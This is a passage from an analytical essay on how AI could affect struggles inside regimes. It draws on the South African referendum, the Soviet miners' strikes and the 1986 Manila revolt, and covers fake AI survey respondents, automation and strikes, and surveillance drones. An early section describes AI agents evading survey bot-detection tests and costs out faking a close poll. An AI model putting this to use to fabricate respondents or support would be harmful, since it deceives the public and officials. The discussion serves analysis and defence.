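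So few fake respondents would be enough because the race was close. If *n* real people answer a poll and a share *s* of them supports the leading side, then *n*(2*s* − 1) fake respondents supporting the other side will produce a tie. With 1,600 real answers and the leading side on 50.5%, that is 16 fakes. If the leading side has 58%, as de Klerk's reforms did in one poll, a tie takes 256 fakes, or about one in seven of all the answers. Fake respondents can therefore tip a close poll much more easily than they can create a large lead. Westwood adds that polls which recruit people by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

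Defences also work better than Westwood's results might suggest. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed a set of detection tests and tried them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people surveyed in person, though some of those failures may have been humans cheating. The tests caught all six agents built by outside experts who didn't know what the tests were. They never caught a seventh agent, whose designer had full knowledge of them, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1.

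That price would deter someone trying to make money from surveys, but not a political operator, since 52 completed surveys at $6.23 each would cost about $324. The operator would still have to learn the tests and get the fake people selected for the poll.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger, though one member of their team works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Fake respondents also predate AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in which people pose as eligible participants for money.

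Careless fakery can be obvious. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and was expected to draw about 60 replies. It received 32 in its first three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth.

### Who would believe it?

Ordinary voters are probably the easiest audience to fool, since each sees only a small part of the country. In Little and colleagues' model, people protest more readily when they expect others to join them, so faking support for the rival could create real support. The rival would then have popular allies, who would want something in return.

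Westwood warns that fake poll respondents could mislead officials and legislators about what the public wants. A doctored poll in February 1992 might have reassured a few National Party legislators who were thinking of defecting, at least until the next by-election. Unlike the referendum, it could not have given civil servants a lawful reason to obey.

Officers have more practical concerns, such as Meiring's question about the morning after a coup. Garrison commanders and conscripts, who hear what their families think, can give a general some idea of whether people would obey. A million supportive comments online would add little, particularly if the streets outside the barracks were quiet.

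Softliners most need to convince hardliners that their public support is real, and hardliners are usually the best placed to check. Hardliners have the police and their files, so they can trace accounts and question supposed supporters. AI that reads public opinion may help them too. They also have good reason to want the support to be fake. If they are still unsure, they can challenge the softliner to fill a square with supporters.

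Foreign governments don't always act on what their diplomats and election observers tell them. After Belarus's presidential election in August 2020, officials announced that Alexander Lukashenko had won about 80% of the vote. Russia and China congratulated him, while the European Union rejected the result. Huge crowds protested, but Lukashenko survived because the security forces kept obeying him. Officials could announce the figure without AI because they controlled the count, and the people who mattered most to his survival did not have to believe it.

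A softliner seldom has that control. He or she could use AI to forge evidence such as tally sheets or film of long queues, but the election commission can contradict it the same day. Fakery therefore favours the dominant faction, which can invent supporters to match a rival's real ones and perhaps leave wavering colleagues unsure which side is larger. Used this way, AI would more easily neutralise popular support than replace it.

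A mandate deters hardliners only if real voters might act on it, and too few of Khatami's voters did. Invented voters can't act, so hardliners who suspect that a softliner's support is fake have much less to fear from ignoring it.

### The case for a bluff

A bluff may not have to last long, because struggles inside a regime can end within days, as the Soviet hardliners' coup did in August 1991. To tell humans from machines, Zhang and colleagues needed carefully tested methods and a survey of 211 people in person. A security service in a crisis may have no such tests ready. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real grassroots campaigns also arrive in sudden bursts, so they are hard to tell from coordinated fakes.

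Hardliners might also give way without being convinced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hardliner loses 4 points by giving way, 10 by defying real public support and none by defying fake support. The expected loss from defiance is 10 times the chance that the support is real, so the hardliner should give way whenever that chance is above 40%. A hardliner who puts it at 45% should therefore give way even though they think the support is probably fake.

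Viljoen may have pulled off a bluff of this kind. The opinion article in The Citizen that recounts Meiring's question argues that he conned Mandela into believing in an army coup that was never likely. But Viljoen was a former head of the armed forces with real armed followers, so dismissing his threat would have been reckless. A little-known minister with a million new online admirers would start with a much lower *r*. The numbers also depend on hardliners weighing risks coolly, whereas Przeworski describes them as insensitive to risk. A bluff may work better on the opportunists around them, who mainly want to be on the winning side. If it succeeds, the rival takes office with no organised supporters to call on when the hardliners recover.

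By the same calculation, AI can hurt a rival who has faked nothing. Suppose hardliners would once have put the chance that a rival's support was real at 90%, but now put it at 30% because they know how easily AI can invent people. Their expected loss from defiance falls from 9 to 3, less than what they would lose by giving way, so they defy a real majority. Schroeder and colleagues expect real people to be falsely accused of being bots, and think some bot operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. A dominant faction could plant clumsy fake accounts praising its rival and then expose them.

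Voting in person makes accusations of faked support harder to sustain. If de Klerk had relied on an online petition, the Conservatives could have claimed that software had produced half the signatures. In the referendum, yes voters went to polling stations in their own towns, where their Conservative neighbours were voting too.

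## Strikes: the Soviet miners, 1989 to 1991

Hardliners can dismiss a petition as the work of software, but not a coal shortage caused by a strike. Soviet miners stopped work across the country in July 1989 and again in spring 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, used the first strike against officials who were obstructing his reforms. The second strengthened his rival, Boris Yeltsin, at Gorbachev's expense.

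### July 1989

The first strike began on 10 July 1989 at a single mine in Mezhdurechensk, in the Kuzbass coalfield of western Siberia. Within a week, 158 Kuzbass mines had closed and 177,862 miners were on strike, according to *The Soviet Miners' Strike, July 1989* (Friedgut and Siegelbaum, 1990). The strike also spread to the Donbass, an older coalfield in eastern Ukraine, to Vorkuta in the Arctic and to Kazakhstan. Friedgut and Siegelbaum put the total at about 500,000 strikers, while *Barriers to Collective Action* (Crowley, 1994) counts more than 400,000. The country had about a million coal workers, so roughly 40 to 50 percent of them had stopped work.

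Miners earned about 450 rubles a month, nearly twice the industrial average, but there was little to buy. They came up from the pits black from head to toe, and their soap ration was 200 grams a month. In a survey of 216 mine workers, half of the strikers had between five and nine square metres of living space per person, and nearly a quarter had less than four. Three-quarters of those surveyed gave frustrated expectations as the main cause of the strike. Gorbachev's perestroika, or restructuring, had promised change, but they had seen none.

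The miners of Donetsk, the main city of the Donbass, drew up 47 demands. They wanted 800 grams of soap and a six-year limit on the wait for housing, but their first demand was full legal and economic autonomy for the mines, which would have ended the Coal Ministry's control from Moscow.

The miners were well organised for people who had never gone on strike before. On 19 July the men of one Donetsk mine marched eight kilometres in their work clothes, with their lamps lit, to the square outside the regional party headquarters. By the next morning all 21 of the city's mines were on strike. Miners occupied the square for five days in their normal shifts, with foremen marking attendance. They had the city's alcohol outlets closed, and most mines kept their pumps and ventilation running so that the men would have jobs to go back to.

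Previous promises had come to nothing, so the miners were careful about the settlement. In one Donbass town, they left a draft agreement with party officials for typing and got it back with several clauses missing or changed. The strike officially ended only when the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, signed a schedule that set a deadline for each promise and named the institution responsible for it. Friedgut and Siegelbaum report that the strike cost the economy four billion rubles.

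Gorbachev had at first criticised the strikers for endangering his reforms, but he soon changed his approach. Handelman (1989) reported from Moscow that members of the party elite were urging him to use a "strong stick", but he asked the party's Central Committee, "Why panic when revolutionary processes have become a reality?" *Gorbachev Urges Reform in Local Councils*, in the Harvard Crimson, describes a speech to the legislature in which he blamed the ministry and local officials for the strike and told councils to replace people without waiting for the next elections.

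The miners had already removed about a third of Donetsk's mine directors, and three Donbass towns had replaced party secretaries whose dismissal the strikers demanded. Friedgut and Siegelbaum argue that these lower officials were the foundation of the silent opposition to perestroika, and that too many layers of bureaucracy protected them for Gorbachev to reach them from Moscow. The strike therefore helped a softliner by forcing out officials he could not reach from the top.

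When railway workers threatened to strike on 1 August, he warned that the government might have to take harsher measures. In October the legislature banned strikes in mining, rail transport and other vital industries.

### Spring 1991

Vorkuta's miners defied the ban within weeks. *The Workers' Movement in Russia* (Clarke, Fairbrother and Borisov 1995) describes a political strike there that autumn, whose demands included an end to the Communist Party's constitutional monopoly on power. The Kuzbass strike leaders made contact with Yeltsin and consulted him before a strike in July 1990. But a political strike in January 1991 failed badly, which suggests that the leaders could not simply call miners out on a politician's behalf.

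By March, inflation had cancelled out the miners' pay rises, and this time they did strike. Many now demanded that Gorbachev resign, that the national parliament dissolve and that the mines pass to the republics' governments. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Applauds Coal Miners in Strike Aimed at Ousting Gorbachev* (1991), a union leader explained the change by saying that in 1989 "we still believed in a good czar". Vorkuta was now the moderate coalfield, and miners elsewhere mocked its economic programme as "sausage demands".

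The numbers for 1991 are less certain. Organisers claimed as many as 400,000 strikers at the peak, but Siegelbaum's *The Miners' Strike of 1991* describes participation by individual mines as spotty. In the Rostov region, the union said all 24 mines had joined, while the state news agency counted 11 out of 49. The organisers' total is probably an upper limit.

Yeltsin met the Kuzbass leaders on 11 March and told them their demands were justified. The leaders promised to protect his political position. In April the central government agreed to double miners' pay over the next year, but the strikers turned it down. Late that month, Yeltsin joined Gorbachev and the leaders of eight other republics in a statement calling for an end to strikes. One Kuzbass leader told a Moscow newspaper that Yeltsin "has betrayed us" (Siegelbaum 1991, *Miners' Hopes Deferred*).

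Yeltsin repaired the damage by going to Siberia. On 1 May, in the Kuzbass city of Novokuznetsk, he signed a resolution in front of 5,000 workers to bring Russia's mines under the republic's jurisdiction. The mines would choose their form of ownership and keep 80% of any hard currency they earned. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin, Coal Miners Reach Agreement* (1991) quotes the chairman of the city's strike committee on whether the Soviet government would agree: "What choice will they have?" The Soviet government transferred the mines on 6 May, and two days later the Kuzbass committees voted to suspend the strike.

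Yeltsin was lucky in his timing, because the strike was already running down when he settled it. Miners at more than 60 mines had already returned to work in the last two weeks of April. In the Kuzbass, however, more than 80% of miners were still on strike the day he arrived, and strike leaders there said they would probably have continued without his offer. They planned to spend the next two months studying how to run a mine and campaigning for him in the June presidential election, which he won.

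### How withheld labour becomes leverage

A strike hurts whoever governs, even if someone else caused the grievance. Gorbachev was responsible for the steelworks and power stations that ran short of coal, although he had not built the miners' cottages or set their soap ration. The damage grows over time as customers use up their coal stocks and have to shut down.

Force was a poor remedy for the miners' strikes. Soviet troops had shot striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962, and the authorities could have done so again, but even a successful assault on the square in Donetsk would not have produced any coal. About half of the Donbass mines were more than 700 metres deep, and soldiers with no training could hardly have worked them. The authorities considered bringing in strikebreakers in 1989 but dropped the idea for fear of incidents.

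Suppose a strike does the government 10 points of harm a day, the miners can hold out for 20 days, and meeting their demands would do 100 points of harm (the numbers are invented). Waiting would do 200 points of harm, so the government should concede. If the miners could last only eight days, waiting would do 80, and the government should wait. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how long it can hold out, which may be why some strikes last long after both sides would have been better off settling.

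A rival can benefit from the same strike because the rival gives up less by making the concession. The central government stood to lose revenue and authority by handing over the mines. Yeltsin was giving away control he did not yet have, and he gained votes and territory by doing so. The miners also had more reason to believe his promises, because he had not yet broken one to them, as the central government had.

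Popular allies like the miners can change sides. In 1989 many strike leaders thought they were advancing Gorbachev's reforms, but less than two years later they were trying to remove him. The Independent Miners' Union, which grew out of the strikes, stayed loyal to Yeltsin until the spring of 1994, when some Vorkuta mines struck for his resignation.

Scholars disagree about what the miners got for their loyalty. Siegelbaum thinks they had little to show for it. Crowley points out that in the early 1990s their wages rose faster than prices and they did better than other workers, while coal subsidies took up about a fifth of Russian state revenue. Both could be right, since miners can be well paid while their industry declines. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the miners had been decisive only within a struggle between factions of the ruling group, and Yeltsin needed them less once he had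 won it.

### What automation does to a strike

Automation can weaken a strike well before it makes workers unnecessary. If machines maintain 60% of coal output in the invented example, the government loses 4 points a day instead of 10. Over twenty days it loses 80 points, less than the 100 it would lose by settling, so it waits. The break-even point is 50% of output. In practice it may be lower, because a government can send whatever coal it has to power stations and hospitals first.

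During the French pension strikes of December 2019, most Paris metro lines closed or ran a reduced service, but the two driverless lines ran normally. The strikers still disrupted the city because most of the network needed drivers.

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) relied on forecasts from 2017 in which transport, production and routine office work were most at risk of automation and highly skilled work was fairly safe. AI agents have since made their fastest progress at skilled desk work, especially programming. A government could therefore find it easier to replace the engineers who write a railway's scheduling software than the crews who repair its track. A strike by programmers also tends to do damage slowly, because existing software usually keeps working from day to day without them.

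Physical work is different when stopping it does harm quickly. Electricity is the extreme case, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Control rooms already automate much of that balancing, but people still have to repair fallen lines and failed transformers. When a port stops working, factories can last a few days before they run out of parts. A coal stoppage takes longer than either to do harm, because there are stockpiles.

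Mining is more automated than many other kinds of heavy work. In May 2025 Huaneng, a Chinese state-owned power company, put 100 driverless electric trucks into service at its Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. These systems replace drivers, but they still need people to lay explosives, change tyres, repair vehicles and maintain the radio network that the trucks depend on. If all those people leave, the trucks will stop too, though perhaps not immediately.

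Such a fleet would have been more useful against the Kuzbass, where much of the coal came from open pits, than against the Donbass. One Soviet miner told a party congress in 1986 that his team was using the same jackhammers as fifty years before. Machines can also cut coal underground, but deep, hot and gassy seams are much harder to automate than an open pit. So the Kuzbass miners, who were Yeltsin's closest allies in the coalfields, would have been easier to replace than the miners in Ukraine.

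Using AI to run mines, ports and offices would also make a government vulnerable to stoppages at the data centres that host the AI, and in their power and cooling. Data centres employ few people relative to their economic importance, and technicians on site still do most of the work of replacing failed hardware.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument beyond strikes in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because the states' revenue comes from oil. A government that depends on taxes from productive workers has a selfish reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that reason everywhere. As AI takes over the work, they argue, companies and states will earn their income from AI rather than from people, so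 they will invest less in people. People will then have little bargaining power to demand a share of that income.

Drago and Laine think the outcome can be avoided. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. They recommend spreading AI that makes individuals more productive, and strengthening institutions before people lose their economic power.

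History gives the argument some support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why rulers extended the vote and finds that they often needed mass armies and, later, educated workers. But the review also notes that schooling took decades to pay off and benefited the whole economy, so any single factory owner had little to gain from it. Economic need alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the schools were built.

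The Soviet coalfields suggest something similar. The state badly needed coal but left miners in overcrowded housing, even as warnings about their discontent passed up and down the hierarchy for months. It acted when they stopped work. The nearby steelworks are better evidence for Drago and Laine, because there the need for labour did bring investment without a general strike. Crowley describes how steel plants competed for scarce labour by providing housing, childcare, holidays, cars and food, though they gave the most to the workers they most needed.

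Boix distinguishes two levels of automation. With "quasi-automation", AI does most jobs but employers still need highly skilled people, so rulers have a reason to educate at least some of the population. With full automation, employers need no workers, and all the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Boix thinks democracies may cope because politicians who ignore those harmed by automation can lose elections. Rulers of a closed regime don't face that pressure, and they could become immune to most strikes long before full automation, while they still need a minority of workers.

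### Would the remaining workers strike for everyone else?

That minority supports a more hopeful reply. Automation may shift power from 100,000 drivers to a few thousand technicians, grid engineers and data-centre staff. A small group is easier to organise, and its stoppage could do as much damage as the old mass strike. In November 2025, during a shutdown of the American government, absences among unpaid air traffic controllers helped lead regulators to cut flights at 40 major airports. Congress ended the shutdown within days, although other pressures were also building.

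Such a group might use its power for a wider public, as Iran's oil workers did in late 1978. They cut off most of the country's oil exports and made political demands alongside economic ones, and the Shah left in January 1979. Huge crowds also supported them, which made them harder to isolate.

Most groups with this kind of leverage use it for themselves. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified the following February raised their wages by 62% over six years and restricted automation. These were reasonable things for a union to want, but they did little for anyone except dockworkers.

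A government can also buy off a small group cheaply. Doubling the pay of 400,000 miners on 450 rubles a month would cost 180 million rubles a month, while multiplying the pay of 4,000 technicians on the same wage by five would cost 7.2 million. The steel plants show how well buying off workers can work. Crowley found angry workers and brief strikes in single shops at two plants, in Donetsk and Novokuznetsk, but neither plant joined the miners in 1989. A steelworker who led a failed strike risked losing benefits as well as wages, including a flat, a nursery place and a summer holiday. Simon Clarke has objected that if benefits explained the difference, women and workers in light industry, who received fewer of them, would have been more militant than miners, but they were not. Benefits may therefore be only part of the reason the steelworkers did not join, but the managers and workers Crowley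 interviewed mentioned them most often.

Threats can also break a strike. Russia's air traffic controllers supported Yeltsin against the coup of August 1991, and in May 1992 the government rewarded them with a generous pay agreement. They called a strike in August 1992 because officials were not honouring the agreement, but it collapsed after the vice-president threatened to prosecute them and destroy their union. Ronald Reagan went further in 1981, when he dismissed more than 11,000 striking American controllers and kept much of the air traffic moving with supervisors, non-strikers and military staff.

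So a few indispensable technicians might back a softliner they already like, particularly if crowds are in the streets. But relying on them would be risky, because their interests may be closer to the owners' than to those of the drivers the machines replaced, and the government will know all their names.

### Who gains from AI labour

AI workers would give a rival like Yeltsin almost none of the help he got from the miners. The strike helped him because it stopped coal production, which extra labour could not do. To get the same effect from an automated industry, he would have had to halt the central government's machines himself, and people would have blamed him for the power cuts. The miners had stopped work for their own reasons, so he could arrive in Novokuznetsk as the man able to end the strike.

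AI labour could make it easier for a rival who had taken office to neglect the people who had helped. But it would also have made the rival less likely to win in the first place. With enough automated mines in 1991, the central government could have ignored the strikers' demands and kept the coal moving, and Yeltsin would have had little to settle. The dominant faction gains this protection without having to persuade anybody, and the miners would lose about as much whether or not the software also replaced officials and soldiers.

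Automation protects whoever governs from strikes, and that may be a softliner. In 1991 it would have protected Gorbachev from Yeltsin, but in 1989 it would have deprived him of an ally. Driverless trucks would have kept working under the old mine directors, leaving him no strike to use against the officials who were blocking him.

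## Crowds protecting defectors: Manila, February 1986

Whereas the Soviet miners helped Yeltsin by striking, civilians in the Philippines in February 1986 helped a few hundred mutinous soldiers by standing in the road outside their camp. President Ferdinand Marcos had ruled for 20 years and had about 200,000 men in his armed forces, but he left his palace in an American helicopter on the fourth day of the mutiny.

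### The count and the coup plan

Marcos had called an early election for 7 February. His opponent was Corazon Aquino. A gunman had killed her husband, the opposition leader Benigno Aquino, at Manila airport in 1983 while soldiers were escorting him off a plane.

Two days after the vote, computer operators walked out of the official count because the totals on the public scoreboard did not match those on their terminals. UP Diliman's *EDSA People Power Revolution* (2024) puts their number at 35 and describes how protests spread after they left. The legislature, which Marcos's party controlled, declared him the winner anyway. Aquino called for boycotts and civil disobedience.

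The operators were convincing because they had handled the figures themselves. A government could now run such a count with very few staff, leaving no operators to walk out. Outsiders could still expose fraud if every polling station published its own result, and AI would help them add up the results quickly.

A group of younger officers, the Reform the Armed Forces Movement (RAM), had been planning a coup. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos's fall* describes a plan to attack the palace at 2 a.m. on Sunday 23 February, with 80 men coming through the palace park, 30 crossing the river and car bombs as the signal. Juan Ponce Enrile, Marcos's long-serving defence minister, was to take over. StuartXchange, a website whose hour-by-hour chronology draws on press reports and memoirs, says he was still polishing a speech announcing himself as head of a junta a day before the planned attack.

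One of RAM's recruits inside the palace lost his nerve and confessed to his commander, the son of the armed forces chief, General Fabian Ver. The Vers turned the recruit into a double agent. They put 3,629 men around the palace and laid explosives along the river. Colonel Gregorio Honasan, who was to lead the river party, later admitted that the attack would have been a "wipe-out".

### Four days on the avenue

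On Saturday 22 February, Enrile learned that the government had arrested men who knew about the plot. He chose to gather his followers rather than scatter them, and they met at Camp Aguinaldo, the defence ministry's base on a wide avenue known as EDSA. General Fidel Ramos, the deputy chief of the armed forces, joined him three hours after Enrile's first call. At 6:45 p.m. they told reporters that they no longer recognised Marcos as commander-in-chief. Enrile admitted that his side had stolen 350,000 votes in his own region, but he did not mention the coup plan because he and RAM had decided that the public would not support them if it knew.

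Enrile also phoned Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, to say that he himself would be dead within an hour. One Aquino supporter remembers that Sin first told people on the radio to stay at home, and that a bishop had to call him again. At about 9 p.m., Sin broadcast a different message on Radio Veritas, a Catholic station: "I am calling our people to support our two good friends" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

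Thousands came, but most went home to sleep. StuartXchange cites an estimate that the crowd had shrunk from 20,000 to about 2,000 by 4 a.m. on Sunday. That was probably the best time to attack, but Ver was only then gathering his commanders, and Marcos was ill in bed.

The Marines set out on Sunday afternoon, when several hundred thousand people were already in the streets. A reporter travelling with them described the advance in The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos regime totters following revolt of loyalists*. Some 700 men in seven armoured carriers, jeeps and trucks met a barricade, turned off across a field and smashed through a wall, but a parked Volkswagen Beetle blocked their way. While they tried to lift it, nuns and other protesters placed themselves in front of the carriers. The Marines' commander, General Artemio Tadiar, radioed for instructions. According to StuartXchange,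 his superior, General Josephus Ramas, replied, "Ram through the crowds, regardless of casualties." Tadiar did not carry out the order and withdrew after four hours.

The government did better on Monday, when riot troops used tear gas and truncheons before dawn to open a path and Marines under Colonel Braulio Balbas entered Camp Aguinaldo, which the rebels had left for Camp Crame across the avenue. StuartXchange lists 3 howitzers, 28 mortars and 1,000 rifles aimed at the rebel headquarters from 200 metres away. But soon after 6 a.m. the helicopters that were supposed to attack Camp Crame (five or seven, depending on the account) landed there instead, and their crews joined the rebels. The pilots of two jets also had orders to bomb the camp, and the Inquirer's *Timeline* (2014) recounts that they flew away without doing so.

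At 9 a.m. Ramas ordered Balbas to fire. Balbas replied that he was still positioning his guns and looking for maps. Ramas repeated the order at 9:20, and Balbas gave much the same answer. Early on Tuesday the government cancelled the attack on Camp Crame. Aquino and Marcos each took the presidential oath that day, and Marcos left the palace shortly after 9 p.m.

### How much the Americans did

The United States gave Marcos military aid and had bases in the Philippines. On Sunday the White House said it could not continue that aid if Marcos used it against soldiers with "substantial popular backing" (Reagan Library, 1986). A day later it called attempts to keep the regime going by violence "futile". Marcos telephoned Senator Paul Laxalt, a friend of President Ronald Reagan, to ask whether he should resign. Laxalt told him to "cut, and cut cleanly", according to the Inquirer.

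The spokesman read out the threat to end aid at 5:18 p.m. in Washington, which was 6:18 on Monday morning in Manila. Tadiar had withdrawn the evening before, and the helicopters were landing at almost that minute. Reagan's diary, in the Philippine Diary Project's *Saturday, February 22, 1986* (1986), shows that on Sunday morning, Washington time, he approved a private letter begging Marcos not to use force. The column had already turned back by then. So American pressure probably did more to get Marcos out of the palace than to save the camp on Sunday.

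A RAM officer told The Christian Science Monitor that American monitoring teams had also passed the rebels information about troop movements and orders. *The Philippines' precarious democracy* argues that encouraging signals from the Americans had been critical to the plotters even before the revolt. A foreign patron (an outside government or business group that backs a faction) can therefore help before it says anything in public.

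### Counting the crowd and the rebels

Popular accounts often speak of one or two million people on EDSA. The Los Angeles Times' *Filipinos Mark Anniversary of ‘People Power’* (1987) puts the 1986 crowd in the hundreds of thousands and the anniversary crowd a year later at a million. Ramos remembered seeing about three kilometres of highway full of people. If the road and its pavements were 50 metres wide, that stretch covered 150,000 square metres, enough for 300,000 people at two per square metre or 600,000 at four. A million would have meant nearly seven per square metre, which is a dangerous crush. Others stood in side streets, and different people came on different days, so the larger figures may be reasonable as totals for everyone who took part.

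The rebels exaggerated their numbers. Ramos told Agapito Aquino, Benigno's brother, that he had about 3,000 people, but a later account put the number of soldiers at 300. Other estimates for the first night and the next day range from 320 to 500. The Los Angeles Times' *Marcos Declares Emergency; Won’t Quit, Threatens Force* reported that the rebels numbered about 2,000 by Monday, after many defections.

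### How the crowd protected the camp

Three hundred men with rifles could not have held Camp Crame for long against artillery. The civilians made an attack harder, both politically and physically. Killing a few hundred mutineers would have looked like the end of a coup, but firing through a crowd of families and nuns would have been a massacre in front of the world's press. The barricades, which included cars, could not stop an armoured column for long, but they slowed it enough for people to sit down in front of it.

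The delay gave other officers time to choose sides. Ramos and his staff spent Sunday telephoning commanders, classmates and relatives in loyal units. Each officer faced Przeworski's counting problem of wanting to know how many others would defect, and the continued delay of the attack was an encouraging sign.

The attackers also knew some of the people in the crowd. A former neighbor of Tadiar's took his hand, and her son reminded the general that he used to come over to play with Tadiar's boy. An old classmate embraced him in tears. Tadiar's uncle appealed to him on the radio. These meetings made it hard for him to treat the people in the road as an enemy, though it would be wrong to conclude that they alone stopped the column.

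By Monday morning the government had three forces that might each have been enough to destroy the camp: Balbas's guns, the helicopters and the jets. Their decisions to refuse were not independent. When Balbas received his order to fire, the Marines had already turned back once and the helicopters had landed in the camp he was aiming at. If each unit had independently had an even chance of refusing, all three would have refused only one time in eight.

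The crowd could protect the camp only up to a point. Riot troops used tear gas to move people away from one gate without seriously hurting anyone, and after that the camp's survival depended on officers refusing to attack it.

The defectors helped the crowd in return. They had weapons, maps and a chain of command, and Ramos used the radio to send people to weak points in the barricades. The mutiny also gave Aquino's supporters an opening they had lacked. Sin told Aquino that without it she could demonstrate every day and still not become president.

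### What Enrile could no longer claim

Enrile was a factional rival rather than an obvious softliner. He had helped run the dictatorship, had publicly admitted by late 1984 that he would like to be president, and had planned a junta. On Saturday evening he said he would not serve under Aquino even if she took office.

The people outside Enrile's gate had mostly come to support Aquino. They cheered him when he crossed the avenue on Sunday, but Honasan later said his worst fear had been that they might turn against the soldiers. On Monday opposition leaders told Aquino that Enrile had stopped mentioning her name, and she agreed that she had to take the oath of office. On Tuesday morning Marcos offered to cancel the election and stay on as honorary president while Enrile ran the country. Enrile declined, saying RAM regarded Aquino as the rightful president. He may have been sincere, but accepting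 would also have required him to announce a deal with Marcos to several hundred thousand of Aquino's supporters.

The restraint did not last. Enrile became Aquino's defence minister, but she removed him in November 1986 amid rumours of a coup. RAM's officers, who thought they had made the popular revolt possible and deserved a say in government, tried several times to overthrow her. By then they no longer relied on her supporters for protection.

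### Finding the plot and stopping the appeal

Marcos's government found the coup plan without AI. Ver could have arrested the leaders on Saturday morning, but he chose to let them attack so he could catch them in the act. Better detection would not have changed that choice.

AI might have been more useful to Marcos against officers who were only pretending to be loyal. General Prospero Olivas, who commanded the riot police, promised Ramos his support on Saturday evening and later told Marcos that the crowd was too large for his men to disperse. Software that transcribed commanders' calls could have exposed him within minutes. It might also have exposed the pilots' leader, who agreed by telephone to defect. Ver would still have needed trustworthy replacements and staff who dared to warn him. On Saturday afternoon, while Enrile was gathering troops, Ver was at a wedding and his men were too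 frightened of him to interrupt.

The radio appeal was more vulnerable. At 8:15 p.m. on Saturday, 45 minutes before Sin's appeal, Ver ordered the head of military intelligence to destroy Radio Veritas. That officer was preparing to join the rebels, so he sent a team only to look around. Armed men wrecked the main transmitter at about 5:30 the next morning, but by then the crowd knew where to go. If Ver could have cut the signal himself, the first night's crowd would probably have been smaller, although Aquino's supporters were also organising by telephone and through churches.

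Cutting off a network can also bring people into the streets. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025. Protests followed, police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. Tanzania's government cut internet access on election day that October. Its security forces shot many protesters, and it stayed in power. Neither case shows the effect of the shutdown alone, because both governments also shot protesters.

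False information helped the rebels. On Monday morning June Keithley, broadcasting for them from a borrowed station, announced that Marcos had fled. He had not, but people poured onto EDSA to celebrate, enlarging the crowd that protected the rebels. When Marcos came on the air, a man in the camp insisted that it was a tape. Marcos had to appear live with his family, including a grandson running around the room, to show that he was still there. Convincing AI video would weaken that kind of proof, for a president or for a defector whom the government has reported dead.

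### Drones, cameras and the people in the road

Drones would remove two of the ways in which the crowd protected Camp Crame, because they can fly over barricades and nobody can take their operators by the hand. The operators can still see people on a screen, but that may not be enough to stop them from attacking. A United Nations inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province. The comparison with Manila is loose, because those victims were foreigners in a war. In Myanmar, the army bombed its own citizens from a powered paraglider in October 2025, killing more than 20 at a festival where people were also protesting against the junta.

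An autonomous weapon would stop for a crowd if its designers had programmed it to and its commanders had kept that rule. It could be safer than a frightened conscript. But the dominant faction would normally set the rules, and it would need only one system that obeyed. Balbas's excuse about the maps would not have helped the rebels against a gun that could position itself.

Precise weapons could further weaken the crowd's protection. Shelling Camp Crame would have killed many civilians, but a small armed drone might have killed only Enrile during the ten minutes he spent speaking from a platform on Sunday. His death would have given Marcos's enemies another martyr, when Benigno Aquino's murder had already done the government enormous damage. Still, a ruler who could kill the mutiny's leaders without a massacre might think it worth the risk.

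Governments have more often used the technology to watch people at protests. American border officials flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and federal immigration agents scanned the faces of people following and filming them in Minneapolis in January 2026. Police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on marching farmers in 2024. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, covers facial recognition, spyware and phone interception, and warns that fear of reprisals discourages whole communities from taking part in public life.

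During long-running protests in central Tbilisi, Georgia, the authorities used cameras to identify people who blocked the road and fined them 5,000 lari each, about $1,800. In October 2025 parliament replaced such fines with jail. People kept coming, though in smaller numbers than at the start. In Hungary, the government banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition, but at least 100,000 people marched in June 2025. Police then announced they would not pursue the participants, although prosecutors later charged the city's mayor.

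Cameras on EDSA would have mattered most at 4 a.m. on Sunday, when the crowd was down to 2,000 people. They kept the camp from looking deserted until the others returned, and a government can find and punish 2,000 people much more easily than 500,000. Once the larger crowd had formed, its members could reasonably have hoped that the government would fall before it summoned any of them.

### Who gives the order

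Nobody was eager to be the person who had ordered a massacre. When the reporter with the Marines asked Tadiar whether his orders came from Marcos, Tadiar said they came from "an intermediary". On Monday, Balbas tried to find out whether Marcos had really approved the order to fire, but could not reach the officers who might know. Meanwhile, Marcos was on television telling Ver to disperse the crowd "without shooting them". Marcos may have been sincere, or he may have wanted the public to see him say it.

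Automated weapons would remove some of the people who could refuse or delay an order to fire, but someone would still have to launch them. That person would have fewer subordinates to blame, and the system might keep a record of the command. The risk of being held responsible would deter a ruler who expects to lose power and needs a country to take him in. By Monday the Reagan administration was willing to give Marcos a plane and asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rivals Sworn In; U.S. Urges Marcos to Quit*, and firing on the crowd would have put that offer at risk. A younger ruler who expected to win might not care about the record.

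### A defector with loyal machines

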